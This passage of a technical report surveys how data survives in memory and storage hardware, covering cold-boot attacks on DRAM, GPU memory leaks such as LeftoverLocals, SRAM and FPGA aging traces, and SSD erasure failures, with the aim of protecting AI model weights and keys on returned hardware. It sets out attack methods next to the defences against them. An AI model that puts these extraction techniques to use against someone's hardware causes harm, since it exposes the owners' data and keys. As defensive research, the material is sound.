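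Scrambling is much weaker than encryption because the scrambling stream repeats. Intel's DDR3 scrambler used only 16 different 64-byte blocks per memory channel, and reading the memory back after a restart reduced those 16 to one. *Lest we forget* (Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) showed that a thief needed to know at most 128 bytes of the original contents to unscramble everything, and then reduced this to 50 bytes.

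Intel's DDR4 scrambler used 4,096 pseudo-random blocks per channel, which could no longer be reduced to one. Yitbarek and colleagues defeated it by using the stretches of zeros that are common in memory. Scrambling zeros leaves the pseudo-random block itself in memory, and the blocks have regularities that make them recognizable. The group needed less than 16 MB of a memory image to recover all the blocks. They then moved a cooled DDR4 module from one computer to another and recovered a disk-encryption key from it.

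An eight-core machine took just over 21 hours to search 8 GB of memory, so it would take about a week to search a 64 GB server module at the same speed. A server spreads neighboring data across several modules, so one module may hold only part of a key schedule. This gives little protection, because a 64-byte piece from the middle of the schedule contains three complete round keys, enough to calculate the rest.

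Yitbarek and colleagues recommend real encryption. The processor generates a key at startup, keeps it inside the chip, and encrypts everything it sends to memory. A stolen module then contains only unreadable data, even if it was chilled to preserve its contents. The researchers calculated that a fast cipher could do this without delaying memory reads. Intel and AMD now offer memory encryption in server processors, but it protects only operators who have switched it on.

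Encryption still leaves a running server exposed to someone who can tamper with its hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data by placing a device on the connection between the processor and its DDR5 memory. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of the protection. A technician on a repair visit might have the chance to install such a device, but someone who receives the module afterwards would not.

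### DDR4 and DDR5 at room temperature

The firmware company 3mdeb has published some of the few measurements on recent memory. Its *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) reports that a 4 GB Kingston DDR4 desktop module had 6% of its bits wrong after 10 seconds without power, 14% after 20, 23% after 30 and 46% after a minute. After two minutes the error rate was 49.5%, which 3mdeb counted as total loss.

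With 14% of the bits wrong after 20 seconds without cooling, about 27% of the charged cells were empty. By the 2008 measure, a thief would still have a fair chance of recovering a key at that point. After 30 seconds, nearly half of the charged cells were empty, so the chance would be much smaller.

That module was exceptional. 3mdeb tested six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules at about 18 to 19 °C for *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), and all the other modules lost their data within seconds. Even an 8 GB module from the same Kingston family lost almost everything at once. One DDR5 laptop module had only 15% of its bits wrong when the tester restarted the machine immediately after a normal shutdown, but nearly 50% after one second. All three DDR5 desktop modules lost everything in the shortest interruption the testers could manage.

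3mdeb ran each series only once and had trouble timing short interruptions, so "at once" may mean within a few seconds. The company also didn't cool any of the modules, so its tests don't show how well data in DDR5 would survive at −50 °C. Its attempt to test error-correcting memory failed because the firmware overwrote the contents at startup. The results therefore come from consumer modules, and server modules might behave differently.

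The best evidence on cooling newer memory comes from Yitbarek and colleagues, who tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant part of their data within three seconds. At −25 °C, they kept 90% to 99% of their data during a move that took about five seconds. The group expected DRAM to remain vulnerable, because manufacturers can't make the capacitors much smaller without making them less reliable or having to refresh them far more often.

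3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a machine unattended. It found no practical difference between a normal shutdown and a power cut, and a laptop's battery doesn't preserve the memory's contents after shutdown. A sleeping computer, however, continues to refresh its memory, so the contents remain.

### Returned modules and modules taken from a running server

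The slowest module in 3mdeb's tests lost its data after two minutes without power, so a DRAM module that reaches a vendor two days after removal should have lost its data long before it arrives. Chilling it on the way won't restore data that is already gone. Buyers of used memory can't recover the data either, so ordinary DRAM is one of the safest parts that an operator can return or sell.

Data in DRAM is unlikely to survive an ordinary repair, even while the module is still in the building. A technician usually shuts the server down, slides it out of the rack, opens it and unclips the module, which probably takes a few minutes. An operator could make sure the data has faded by requiring a fixed wait of, say, five minutes between disconnecting the power and opening the server. This adds little delay, but it works only if someone other than the technician enforces it and nobody has cooled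 the memory beforehand.

The danger is a prepared person with access to a running server. Cooling is one way to preserve the data, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did it without cooling in *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*. They kept DDR4 laptop modules connected to an external power supply while moving them at 25 °C, and between 12% and 76% of the data survived, depending on the brand. Their best figure, 94%, is less relevant to theft because they had placed the data only in cells they expected to retain it, and a thief can't choose where a victim's data are stored.

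Soldering memory to the board makes removal harder but doesn't prevent it. In *Ice Ice Baby*, Cui and Wu (2023) built a low-cost machine that extracts data from soldered DDR, DDR2 and DDR3 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo*, the machine worked on a Siemens industrial controller and a Cisco desk phone. Like soldered memory, HBM can't be unclipped, because it sits inside the GPU package.

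An opportunist is unlikely to attempt a cold-boot attack in a data center. Pulling memory from a running server crashes it, many servers record when someone opens the lid, and the next inventory would show a missing or different module. A technician working for an intelligence service might accept those risks to get an encryption key. The service could then wait for one of that server's encrypted drives to leave the data center for repair. To prevent this, the operator would have to treat an unexplained crash with signs of tampering as a possible key theft and re-encrypt the drives with new keys.

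### Battery-backed and persistent memory

Storage controllers, the cards that manage a server's drives, often hold recently written data in a small DRAM cache. On older cards, a battery keeps refreshing this cache after a power failure so that the server can finish writing the data to the drives later. If a technician removes the card with its battery attached, the cache may still be readable when the card reaches the depot. It could contain a few gigabytes of the data the server last wrote, such as part of a checkpoint.

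Other designs don't need the battery to last. One type of non-volatile module combines DRAM with flash chips and a small energy reserve, and when the power fails it copies the DRAM's contents to the flash, where they remain indefinitely. Intel's Optane modules, which the company began winding down in 2022, stored data in a material that retains it without power. The largest held 512 GB, about half of a 1 TB model. Yitbarek and colleagues warned in 2017 that a thief wouldn't have to cool such modules.

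A waiting period does not clear data from non-volatile memory modules, so operators should erase or destroy them as they would a drive. Operators first have to identify these modules, which can fit the same slot as ordinary memory and look much like it. The server's inventory or statement of volatility should list the type.

Memory encryption is also harder to apply to persistent memory. If the processor created a new key at every startup, even the owner couldn't read the saved data. The key therefore has to survive a loss of power, and if it is stored on the module, anyone who removes the module takes the key along with the data.

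## Experiments on data left in GPU and on-chip memory

The cold-boot experiments targeted separate memory modules and chips. Most of a running model's weights sit in HBM, inside the GPU package, and the GPU copies them in small pieces to faster memories on the processor chip itself. Data can remain in these memories after use for three reasons. A program may leave data that the next program on the same running GPU can read. Memory cells may keep their charge for a while after the power goes off. Transistors that hold one value for a long time also wear in a way that depends on that value. The best-known GPU leaks all involve running GPUs, so they are poor evidence about an unpowered GPU being shipped to a depot.

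### Data left for the next program

When a program on an ordinary processor asks for memory, the operating system zeroes it first so that the program can't read another program's data. A GPU manages its own memory, and many GPUs didn't guarantee this. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) showed how much leftover data someone with an ordinary user account could recover as a result.

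Their spy program filled the free GPU memory with a marker value and then kept checking how much memory was free. A sudden rise meant that another program had released some. The spy program immediately copied the memory and discarded every 4-kilobyte block that still contained only the marker value. The remaining blocks held the other program's data, but nothing indicated where an image began or how wide it was. The researchers inferred the width from the spacing of similar pixel values, which recur once per row because neighboring rows of a picture look alike. A Fourier transform, which finds regular intervals in a series of numbers, can detect this spacing.

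The researchers loaded 29 photographs with a program of their own and recovered all 29. They also recovered parts of web pages from Google Chrome and text from Adobe Reader. In another test, after the victim's virtual machine had shut down, the attacker used a separate one on the same GPU and recovered 25 of the 29 photographs completely and two partially.

The tests used consumer GPUs with at most 1 GB of memory, but the leak affected the GPU's main memory, which is where a model's weights would be. The tests do not show that data can be recovered from a GPU after it is unplugged, because the GPU had power throughout. Zhou and colleagues could not restart the physical machine between the two users, since a restart would have reset the GPU and its memory.

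AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, describes a later flaw of the same kind, in which Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear the GPU's main memory between programs. AMD does not believe that products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs, have the problem.

### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) described a leak from a much smaller memory. They worked with the security company Trail of Bits, which disclosed the flaw in January 2024. A GPU contains many compute units, each with a small, fast *local memory* for numbers it uses repeatedly. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 units with 64 KB each, about 5.5 MB in total.

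GPUs run a series of short programs called kernels. On the affected GPUs, a kernel could read local memory before writing to it and find whatever the previous kernel had left there. This could take fewer than ten lines of code. Sorensen and Khlaaf tested the attack on a language model with 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers. Each query leaked 5.5 MB per layer, or about 181 MB in total.

Only about 80 MB of that consisted of weights. At five bits per weight, the whole model is about 4.4 GB, so the attacker got less than 2% of it. This was enough to identify which public model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download the rest. To reconstruct the model's answers, the attacker also needed the 4 KB input to the final layer, which fit into local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf made this easier by replacing the victim's matrix multiplication code with a more typical version.

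This method would not work on a secret model, because the model cannot be downloaded. Spying on more queries might not help much either, because the spy sees only what each kernel leaves behind when it finishes, and that is likely to be much the same part of the weights each time.

| GPU vendor | Affected devices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | RX 7900 XT, RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Optional protection, from May 2024 |
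| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; iPad apparently patched, MacBook still affected in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Two phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | None in the researchers' tests, but Google found some | Fix in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | None | Said its devices were not affected |
| Arm | None | Said its devices were not affected |
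| Intel | None | No reply by February 2024 |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest NVIDIA's GPUs may have been unaffected because earlier researchers had already found memory leaks in them. This matters because most large AI data centers use NVIDIA GPUs.

AMD's fix is a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, the mode may reduce performance and is off by default, so operators of AMD's data-center GPUs have to switch it on. Memory also has to be cleared before another program can read it. One existing driver for AMD GPUs wiped local memory with a separate kernel, but a spy's kernel could run before it. In May 2026, AMD (2026) listed another flaw of this type, improper cleanup of shared registers in GPU firmware.

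LeftoverLocals needs a spy program on the same machine to read leftover GPU data while the victim's program runs. It therefore does not show what data remains after someone removes the GPU.

If a server stays on during a repair visit, a technician running diagnostic software might be able to read weights that the last job left in GPU memory, without removing any part. To prevent this, the operator can overwrite the GPU memory and switch the server off completely before the technician gets access.

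### HBM after a loss of power

HBM is a form of DRAM, so its contents also fade once the power is off. In 3mdeb's tests, even the module that kept its data longest lost it within two minutes. HBM might differ somewhat, but several features of a GPU make data harder to steal from it than from a memory module.

One is heat, which shortens the time a DRAM cell keeps its data. If that time halves with every 10 °C rise, an assumption in line with the shorter refresh interval for hot DRAM, a module that takes two minutes to lose its data at 18 °C would take less than seven seconds at 60 °C. A GPU that was working a moment earlier could plausibly be that hot, but it cools after it loses power, so the real time would be somewhat longer.

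A thief could try to chill the memory first, as in the cold-boot experiments, but spraying a GPU from outside would have far less effect than spraying a bare memory module. A large heatsink covers the package, and a GPU under load produces hundreds of watts of heat.

Detaching the memory is even harder. An ordinary module has contacts along one edge and fits into any compatible socket. A stack of HBM sits next to the processor on a shared layer of silicon and is joined to it by 1,024 microscopic data connections. Separating the two would take specialized equipment and probably either heat, which speeds up data loss, or cutting, which could damage the stack. Cui and Wu's machine for reading soldered memory worked on separate chips on a circuit board, which are much easier targets.

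The thief could move the whole GPU to another server without detaching the HBM, but removing the heatsink and GPU takes minutes, and the second server needs more time to start. Restarting the GPU in its original server would be faster, but the thief would then have to load software that reads the memory before the GPU's firmware or driver overwrites it. Someone with that much control over a running server could probably copy the weights from its drives or memory instead.

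These conclusions are inferences from other DRAM and from how manufacturers build GPUs. Measuring how quickly an H100 loses its data at several temperatures would give better evidence, particularly for restarts that last only a second or two. The conclusion is still fairly safe for repair returns, because a GPU spends far longer than a few minutes without power on its way to a depot.

### Encryption of GPU memory

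Encrypting HBM, as some server processors encrypt their DRAM, would protect the weights even if a thief found a way to preserve the memory's contents.

NVIDIA introduced *confidential computing* to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. These features are meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that operates the server. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, list memory encryption and isolated execution among Hopper's features. That description doesn't establish whether data in HBM are encrypted, because a system could encrypt data in the server's own memory and on the way to the GPU but still store them unencrypted in HBM.

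Isolation stops other programs from reading the memory, but not necessarily someone who has physical possession of the GPU. Before relying on confidential computing for returned hardware, an operator should ask NVIDIA whether the GPU encrypts what it writes to HBM and whether NVIDIA's threat model includes physical attacks. The answers may differ between Hopper and the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. If the contents are not encrypted, the protection for a removed GPU comes from the decay of the data in its memory.

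### How memory on a chip ages

Processors also contain static RAM (SRAM), which is faster than DRAM and needs no refreshing while powered. Caches are made of SRAM, and security software sometimes keeps keys there so that they never reach the DRAM modules. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) notes that SRAM retains very little after a brief loss of power, even when it is very cold. However, it can keep its contents if someone maintains its supply voltage while the rest of the chip restarts. *SRAM Has No Chill* presents such an attack, called Volt Boot. Because the SRAM must stay powered throughout, this attack can't recover data from a chip that has already been stored or shipped without power.

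Aging can leave longer-lasting traces in chips. Peter Gutmann wrote about these traces in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (2001), and researchers have since tried to read them in experiments.

An SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, which holds the value in place. When the power comes on, the faster inverter determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences usually determine which inverter is faster. In one microcontroller, about 90% of the cells each started with the same value every time.

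A transistor that stays switched on gradually traps charge in its insulating layer, which makes it switch more slowly, an effect called *bias temperature instability*. If a memory cell holds a 1 for long enough, the transistor maintaining the 1 slows down, and the cell becomes more likely to start as a 0 when powered on. A thief can therefore read the cells' starting values and invert them to estimate what the memory used to hold. This works even if the owner has overwritten the memory, because overwriting doesn't repair the transistors.

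### Secrets recovered from aged SRAM

Mahmod and Hicks (2024) report in *UnTrustZone* that aging takes decades to leave a usable trace under normal conditions. They sped it up by heating the chip and raising its voltage. The most relevant test used a microcontroller with a 128-bit encryption key in its protected memory. They ran it for 16 hours at 85 °C and four times the normal voltage. They then erased the whole chip, switched it on 51 times and took the most frequent starting value of each cell.

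The recovered memory contents were 97.2% correct. An error rate of 2.8% corresponds to about four wrong bits in a 128-bit key, and a computer can try all of the roughly 11 million ways to change up to four bits in seconds. In this test, the part of the memory that held the key happened to contain no errors.

Mahmod and Hicks found 13 devices from eight manufacturers vulnerable, but the accuracy of recovery varied. They recovered up to 95.8% of the bits of a program from another microcontroller, and 79% and 93% from the caches of two processors used in Raspberry Pi computers. Some cells favor one starting value so strongly that aging cannot reverse it. Arm, a major processor designer, took the problem seriously enough to devote its *Architecture Security Advisory* (2023) to SRAM aging attacks.

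The main obstacle for a thief at a repair depot is that the secret must be in memory during those 16 hours, and a cache that lost power at the data center no longer holds it. The attack is more plausible against a chip that loads a permanently stored secret at startup, as some management controllers and security chips on a motherboard may do. The thief could switch on the chip, let it load the secret, and then heat the chip. Mahmod and Hicks did not test a server's security chip or a GPU, and a chip designed to resist tampering might detect the abnormal voltage.

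Other evidence suggests that faint traces might not take decades to form. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), researchers stored the same black-and-white image in six memory chips, kept them at 85 °C and recovered an imprint of the image after as little as four hours. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) equates 48 hours at 80 °C with about 22 days of normal use. At that rate, four hours would correspond to roughly two days of normal use.

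This conversion is rough because the chips were different, and heat without extra voltage had hardly any effect in Mahmod and Hicks's test. The standards for success also differ, because people can recognize a picture with many wrong pixels, but a key with that many wrong bits may be impossible to correct.

### Traces in rented FPGAs

An FPGA is a chip whose internal wiring customers can reconfigure. Amazon's cloud service rented out FPGAs and wiped them between customers. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that the next customer could still detect values the previous one had held on the chip.

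The researchers kept 64 random bits on 64 wire routes for 200 hours, without the extreme voltages of the SRAM experiment. Then they acted as the next customer, loaded their own circuit and set all the routes to 0. Once an hour for 25 hours, they measured how quickly signals traveled along the routes. The transistors on routes that had held a 1 were recovering from their wear, so the delays on those routes changed differently from those on routes that had held a 0.

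The differences were tiny. In a related test on Amazon's FPGAs, 200 hours of wear changed the delay of a short route by at most 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the delay of a route ten times as long by at most 2 picoseconds. A new FPGA in the laboratory showed changes several times larger. Drewes and colleagues attribute the weaker signal on Amazon's FPGAs partly to their age.

A thief would also have to know exactly which routes had held the secret. This is realistic for some published designs, but not for every private one. The trace also fades. When the researchers reversed the values on the new FPGA, routes that had held a 1 returned to their original speed in about 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours.

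An aging trace can still survive a trip to a depot, at least if the chip has held the data for more than five weeks in harsh conditions. In an earlier experiment, which Drewes and colleagues describe, Zick and colleagues held data in an FPGA's memory for 922 hours at high temperature, then left the chip without power for several weeks. They still recovered data, using an external timing device far more precise than anything a cloud customer could use. Of all the experiments in this section, this one most resembles a returned part.

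### A short key or billions of weights

These attacks suit encryption keys much better than weights. A key is short and may stay in the same place for months, and a thief can check each guess by trying to decrypt something with it. Drewes and colleagues measured 64 routes on an FPGA. Recovering a 256-bit key would take four times as many, while a 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits, which is 125 billion times the number of routes they measured.

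A GPU's caches can't preserve a trace of the whole model either. Wang and Oswald report that the H100 has 80 GB of main memory and 50 MB of shared cache, so the cache can hold less than 0.1% of the weights in a full GPU at once. If the GPU reads all 80 GB to generate a piece of text, it has to replace the cache's contents about 1,600 times. The values in the cache's transistors therefore change constantly, which should leave no readable trace of any particular weight.

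HBM is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a finished model's weights can stay in the same cells for months. But HBM is a type of DRAM, which stores bits as charge on capacitors, and the experiments above measured transistors in SRAM and FPGAs. They don't show whether DRAM keeps a comparable trace, or whether anyone could read one from billions of cells inside a GPU package.

Even at the 97.2% accuracy that Mahmod and Hicks achieved with a small microcontroller, about 37% of 16-bit weights would contain at least one wrong bit. A developer may run the same weights on hundreds of GPUs, so combining several copies could reduce the errors. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* found that a majority vote among chips that had held the same data improved the result. If errors were independent, a vote among three copies would reduce the share of wrong bits from 2.8% to about 0.2%, and the share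 of damaged weights from 37% to about 4%. But this would help only if each copy had left a readable trace.

Weights built into an FPGA design are a more realistic target. Drewes and colleagues mention that a thief might want such weights, since they stay fixed while the design runs and the layout of some neural-network designs is public. These models are likely to be small, because the chip must hold the weights in its own circuits. Some specialized AI processors also keep weights in SRAM during use, so their owners have more reason to worry about aging than owners of ordinary GPUs.

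The simplest defense for keys is to avoid leaving the same bits in the same place for long. Drewes and colleagues suggest inverting sensitive data every hour or so, moving it around the chip, or changing keys regularly. An operator can also replace a key when a part that held it leaves the building. The old key is then useless to a thief unless they also have data it still decrypts, such as on a drive that left earlier.

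## The 2011 tests of erasure on solid-state drives

Unlike a memory module, an SSD keeps its data when unplugged, so the owner has to erase it. Software can write new data over the old on a hard disk, but on an SSD the same commands may put the new data somewhere else and leave the old data on the chips. For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) erased drives, took them apart and read the chips directly to measure how much data survived.

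### How old copies survive

Flash memory stores data in pages, now typically 16 KB each, and groups hundreds of pages into a block. A drive can write one page at a time, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To turn 0s back into 1s, the drive has to erase the whole block. Changing a page in place would mean copying the rest of the block elsewhere, erasing the block and writing everything back. This would be slow, and every erasure wears the cells.

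The drive's controller, a small built-in processor, avoids this by writing the new version to an empty page. It then updates a table that links each address the computer uses to a physical page, so the computer reads only the new version. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases its block. According to Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, controllers delay erasing blocks because they first have to move any pages still in use, which slows the drive and wears it out. Controllers also spread writes across all the blocks so that none wears out early, which scatters the old copies.

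Moving pages creates further copies. Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD, dismantled it and found up to 16 old copies of some files. If one of those files held an encryption key, deleting the visible file would leave the other copies on the chips. An operating system can use the TRIM command to tell the drive which addresses it no longer needs, but Wei and colleagues warn that TRIM has no reliable effect on security.

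### The hidden space on a 7.68 TB drive

An SSD contains more flash than the computer can address. The controller uses the extra space to keep empty blocks ready and to replace worn ones. Suppose a drive sold as 7.68 TB contains 8 TiB of flash. One TiB is 2⁴⁰ bytes, so 8 TiB is 8.80 TB, and the drive has about 1.12 TB that ordinary writes cannot address, which is enough to hold the 1 TB model from the opening section.

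The 8 TiB is an assumption, not a manufacturer's figure for a particular data-center drive. It is 14.5% more flash than the advertised capacity, and the drives that Wei and colleagues tested had 6% to 25% more. On a 7.68 TB drive, that range would mean 0.46 to 1.92 TB of hidden space, which could hold a whole model on some drives but less than half of one on others.

The hidden space is made up of different blocks at different times. Suppose a full drive holds a 1 TB model and the owner overwrites every address once. The controller has to erase most of the old blocks to make room for 7.68 TB of new data, but up to 1.12 TB of old data may remain. If the model's files were spread evenly over the drive, up to about 15% of the model would survive. If they were at the addresses the owner overwrote last, all of it could survive. A second pass needs another 7.68 TB of room, so it should remove the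 rest if the controller uses all the blocks in turn.

### Reading the chips directly

Wei and colleagues had to bypass a drive's controller to find out what the drive still held, because the controller would have shown them only the current version of each page. They first filled the drive with a recognizable 88-byte "fingerprint", repeated five times in every 512-byte sector. Each fingerprint had its own sequence number, a checksum and a label for its round of writing. After erasing the drive, they connected its flash chips to a custom circuit board and counted the remaining fingerprints.

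The pattern made it easy to reassemble the data, even on drives that alternated bytes between chips or inverted them. A thief looking for weights would not have such a pattern to work from. The board cost only $1,000 to build, though, and the researchers estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and take only moderate skill.

### Built-in commands, overwriting and magnets

The researchers tested 12 drives, three of which were USB devices. Eight reported supporting a standard command for erasing the whole drive. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably. Two erased only the first address unless someone had recently reset their firmware, though they correctly reported the failure. The seventh drive reported success, but all of its data remained and a computer could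 still open its file system.

Seven drives are too few to give a useful failure rate. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, three failures in seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between 10% and 82%. The drives are also 15 years old. The lasting lesson is that a drive can falsely report that it has been erased. An operator who trusted that report in the 2011 tests would have shipped the drive with all its data.

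Wei and colleagues concluded that owners should test each implementation of a drive's erase function before trusting it. Testing is practical for an AI developer that buys thousands of identical drives. It could fill a few with a pattern, erase them and pay a laboratory to read the chips. The developer would have to repeat the test after a firmware update, because the 2011 results varied between firmware versions.

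Overwriting the whole drive worked better than one might expect from the design of SSDs. The researchers took eight drives that didn't encrypt their data and overwrote each one up to 20 times, in order of address. When the original data had also been written in order, one or two passes cleared seven of the drives, in line with the arithmetic above. The eighth still had about 1% of its data, or 1 GB, after 20 passes. A four-pass military procedure left a single fingerprint on another drive when the researchers had first filled it in random order.

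On a 7.68 TB drive, 1% would be 77 GB, which is less than a tenth of the model but enough to hold many keys. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a NIST draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), says that overwriting is effective on magnetic disks but not on flash SSDs. Overwriting whole drives worked better than that in the 2011 tests, but an owner can't know in advance which drive it will fail on.

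Wei and colleagues tested degaussing, which erases a hard disk with a strong magnetic field, on seven flash chips. They used a machine that the US National Security Agency had evaluated for hard disks, and all the data remained intact. Flash stores data as electric charge, so the researchers had expected the field to affect it only if the induced currents damaged the chips. An SSD degaussed along with a batch of hard disks would therefore still be readable.

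### Single files and free space

Erasing one file while the rest of the drive stays in use was much less successful. An operator might want to do this when replacing an old version of a model on a server. Wei and colleagues filled drives with 1 GB files and applied a different overwriting procedure to each file. They ran the experiment three times, with the procedures in a different order each time, because one procedure could accidentally overwrite data that another had left.

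| Procedure | Data left on SSDs | Data left on the USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, 7 passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| US Air Force 5020 | 5.8–7.3% | 0–63.5% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure emptying of the trash | 67.0% | 9.8% |

Every procedure left at least 4% of the file in its worst run on an SSD, which would be 40 GB of a 1 TB model. Overwriting a single file rarely forces the controller to erase the blocks that hold the original, because the drive has other empty blocks to write to.

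Overwriting the drive's free space failed too. After 100 rounds, between 79% and 87% of the deleted data remained on the SSD. So an operator who deletes a model from a server and keeps using the drive should assume much of the model is still on it, and should erase the entire drive before it leaves the site.

Wei and colleagues proposed that controllers *scrub* old pages by turning their remaining 1s into 0s, which doesn't require erasing the block. On chips that stored one bit per cell, this caused no errors in other pages. On chips with two bits per cell, scrubbing a page always corrupted one other page, and on most of these chips repeated scrubbing caused further errors.

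In *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, Hasan and Ray (2020) recovered some or all of the data from scrubbed chips by using small differences in cell charge. In *Page-overwrite data sanitization in 3D NAND flash*, Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025) still describe instant deletion as difficult, because drives erase data in larger units than they write it.

### The sanitize commands

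When Wei and colleagues ran their tests, a draft standard contained a command to erase every block that held user data, including blocks the computer couldn't reach, but none of their 12 drives supported it. Similar commands now exist for all the main types of drive, including NVMe drives, the fast SSDs common in current servers.

NVMe drives have two commands for erasing everything. *Format* can erase the flash or replace the drive's encryption key. *Sanitize* can do the same, but according to NVM Express' *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?*, it also removes metadata and information from the drive's queues. If a reset interrupts *Sanitize*, it starts again automatically. A technician who pulls the drive out halfway through therefore only delays the rest of the erasure until someone restores the power.

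Sanitize has three methods. *Block erase* resets the flash cells, *overwrite* writes a pattern to every physical location, and *crypto erase* destroys the key to encrypted data. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, advises against overwriting flash because it wears out the drive. That wear matters more for a drive the owner wants to sell than for one that will be shredded. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) explains that the process must also cover the drive's caches and internal memory buffers, and that nobody can read or write the drive until it succeeds.

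Not every drive supports all three methods. Users of a forum run by the computer maker Purism compiled a *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support* from what their drives reported. A 2 TB Corsair drive reported support for none of the three, while a Samsung 990 PRO reported support for block erase and crypto erase. Both are consumer products, but a data center could check a drive model the same way before buying it in bulk.

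A drive's support for an erase command doesn't prove that the command works. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) argues that the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but that this takes too much time and money to recommend. *Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity* (2021) reports growing demand for a command that would verify deletion.

NVMe has since gained something close to this. Normally, a drive does not return data from erased cells, because their contents no longer match their error-correcting codes. Suhler describes an addition that lets the owner read those cells after a successful Sanitize. This would expose a drive that falsely reported success, as long as the controller returned the real contents of the chips. But the check uses logical addresses, so it may not show the hidden space.

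### What erased flash chips still reveal

As of October 2026, a search found no published test that repeated the 2011 experiment with the Sanitize command on NVMe drives. The closest recent work is Buddhanoy's dissertation, which tested block erase on individual commercial chips. Buddhanoy measured the faint traces of data left in the charge of erased cells. Wei and colleagues had set such traces aside and counted only data that remained in digital form.

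In a new Micron chip with 176 layers of cells, Buddhanoy recovered 76.5% of the bits of an image after a block erase. Random guessing would get about 50% right, and always guessing 0 would get 54%, the share of 0s in the image. The traces that allow this recovery form when data stays in the same cells for a long time, so Buddhanoy heated the chips to imitate long storage. Half an hour at 120 °C was equivalent to about nine months at room temperature.

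The best result, about 80%, came after 13 hours at that temperature, equivalent to nearly 20 years by the same conversion. But four days of real storage at 25 °C gave about 70%. The recovery itself also involved heating the chip.

| Chip tested | Bits recovered after block erase |
|---|---|
| Micron, 176 layers, new | 76.5% |
| Micron, 176 layers, 30,000 write cycles | 78.0% |
| YMTC, 64 layers, new | 62.4% |
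| YMTC, 64 layers, 30,000 write cycles | 68.6% |
| Floating-gate design, 64 layers, 3,000 write cycles | 70.6% |
| Floating-gate design, 96 layers, 3,000 write cycles | 67.3% |
| Floating-gate design, 64 layers, two bits per cell, worn out | About 65% |

Recovery at this level is enough to recognize a picture, but not to run a model. If 76.5% of bits are right and the errors are independent, only 1.4% of 16-bit weights would be entirely correct (0.765¹⁶). A 256-bit key would have about 60 wrong bits, too many to correct by trial and error. Old copies of the same key elsewhere on the drive might help a thief correct some of the wrong bits.

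The tests also used unencrypted data and chips that stored one or two bits per cell. Most data-center SSDs store three or four bits per cell, which leaves smaller differences between the charge levels. Buddhanoy's erasure tests did not cover such chips.

Buddhanoy found that writing more data weakens the traces. On a worn floating-gate chip, three rounds of erasing and writing random data before the final erase reduced recovery to about 56%, and the image was no longer visible. An owner worried about laboratory attacks could therefore fill a drive with random data a few times before running Sanitize. Each pass would take about as long as copying the drive, which is about 20 minutes for 7.68 TB.

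### Drives too broken to erase

Sanitize works only on a drive that still accepts commands. If the controller or a power component fails, the drive may stop responding while its flash chips remain intact. Such a drive is more dangerous than a badly erased one because it still holds all the files that were in use when it failed.

A vendor's depot might replace the faulty component, and the drive may then start up with its files accessible as before. Or a thief could remove the flash chips and read them directly, as Wei and colleagues did.

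Recovering data this way has probably become harder since 2011. A modern controller spreads data across many chips, adds error-correcting codes, and often scrambles or encrypts what it writes. Scrambling is a weak defense, since Buddhanoy extracted scrambling keys from commercial flash chips. Reassembling the pages may not require guesswork either, because the controller design that Wei and colleagues simulated stores each page's logical address beside it. Encryption is the more serious obstacle, unless the thief can also get the key.

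Some drives fail only partly, like the SSDs at Meta that became read-only. If the Sanitize command starts and then fails, the drive blocks normal reading, which would stop an ordinary buyer but not someone who reads the chips directly. Suhler notes that an organization may then require the drive to be destroyed.

Meta's newer failure log implied about 460 SSD interruptions a year at a site with 100,000 GPUs. If each interruption meant a failed drive, and a quarter of those no longer accepted commands, the site would have 115 drives a year that it could not erase, or about one every three days. Since nobody can predict which drives these will be, the operator has to either encrypt every drive from the start and store the keys elsewhere, or keep every dead drive and shred it.

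### Old data in new USB sticks

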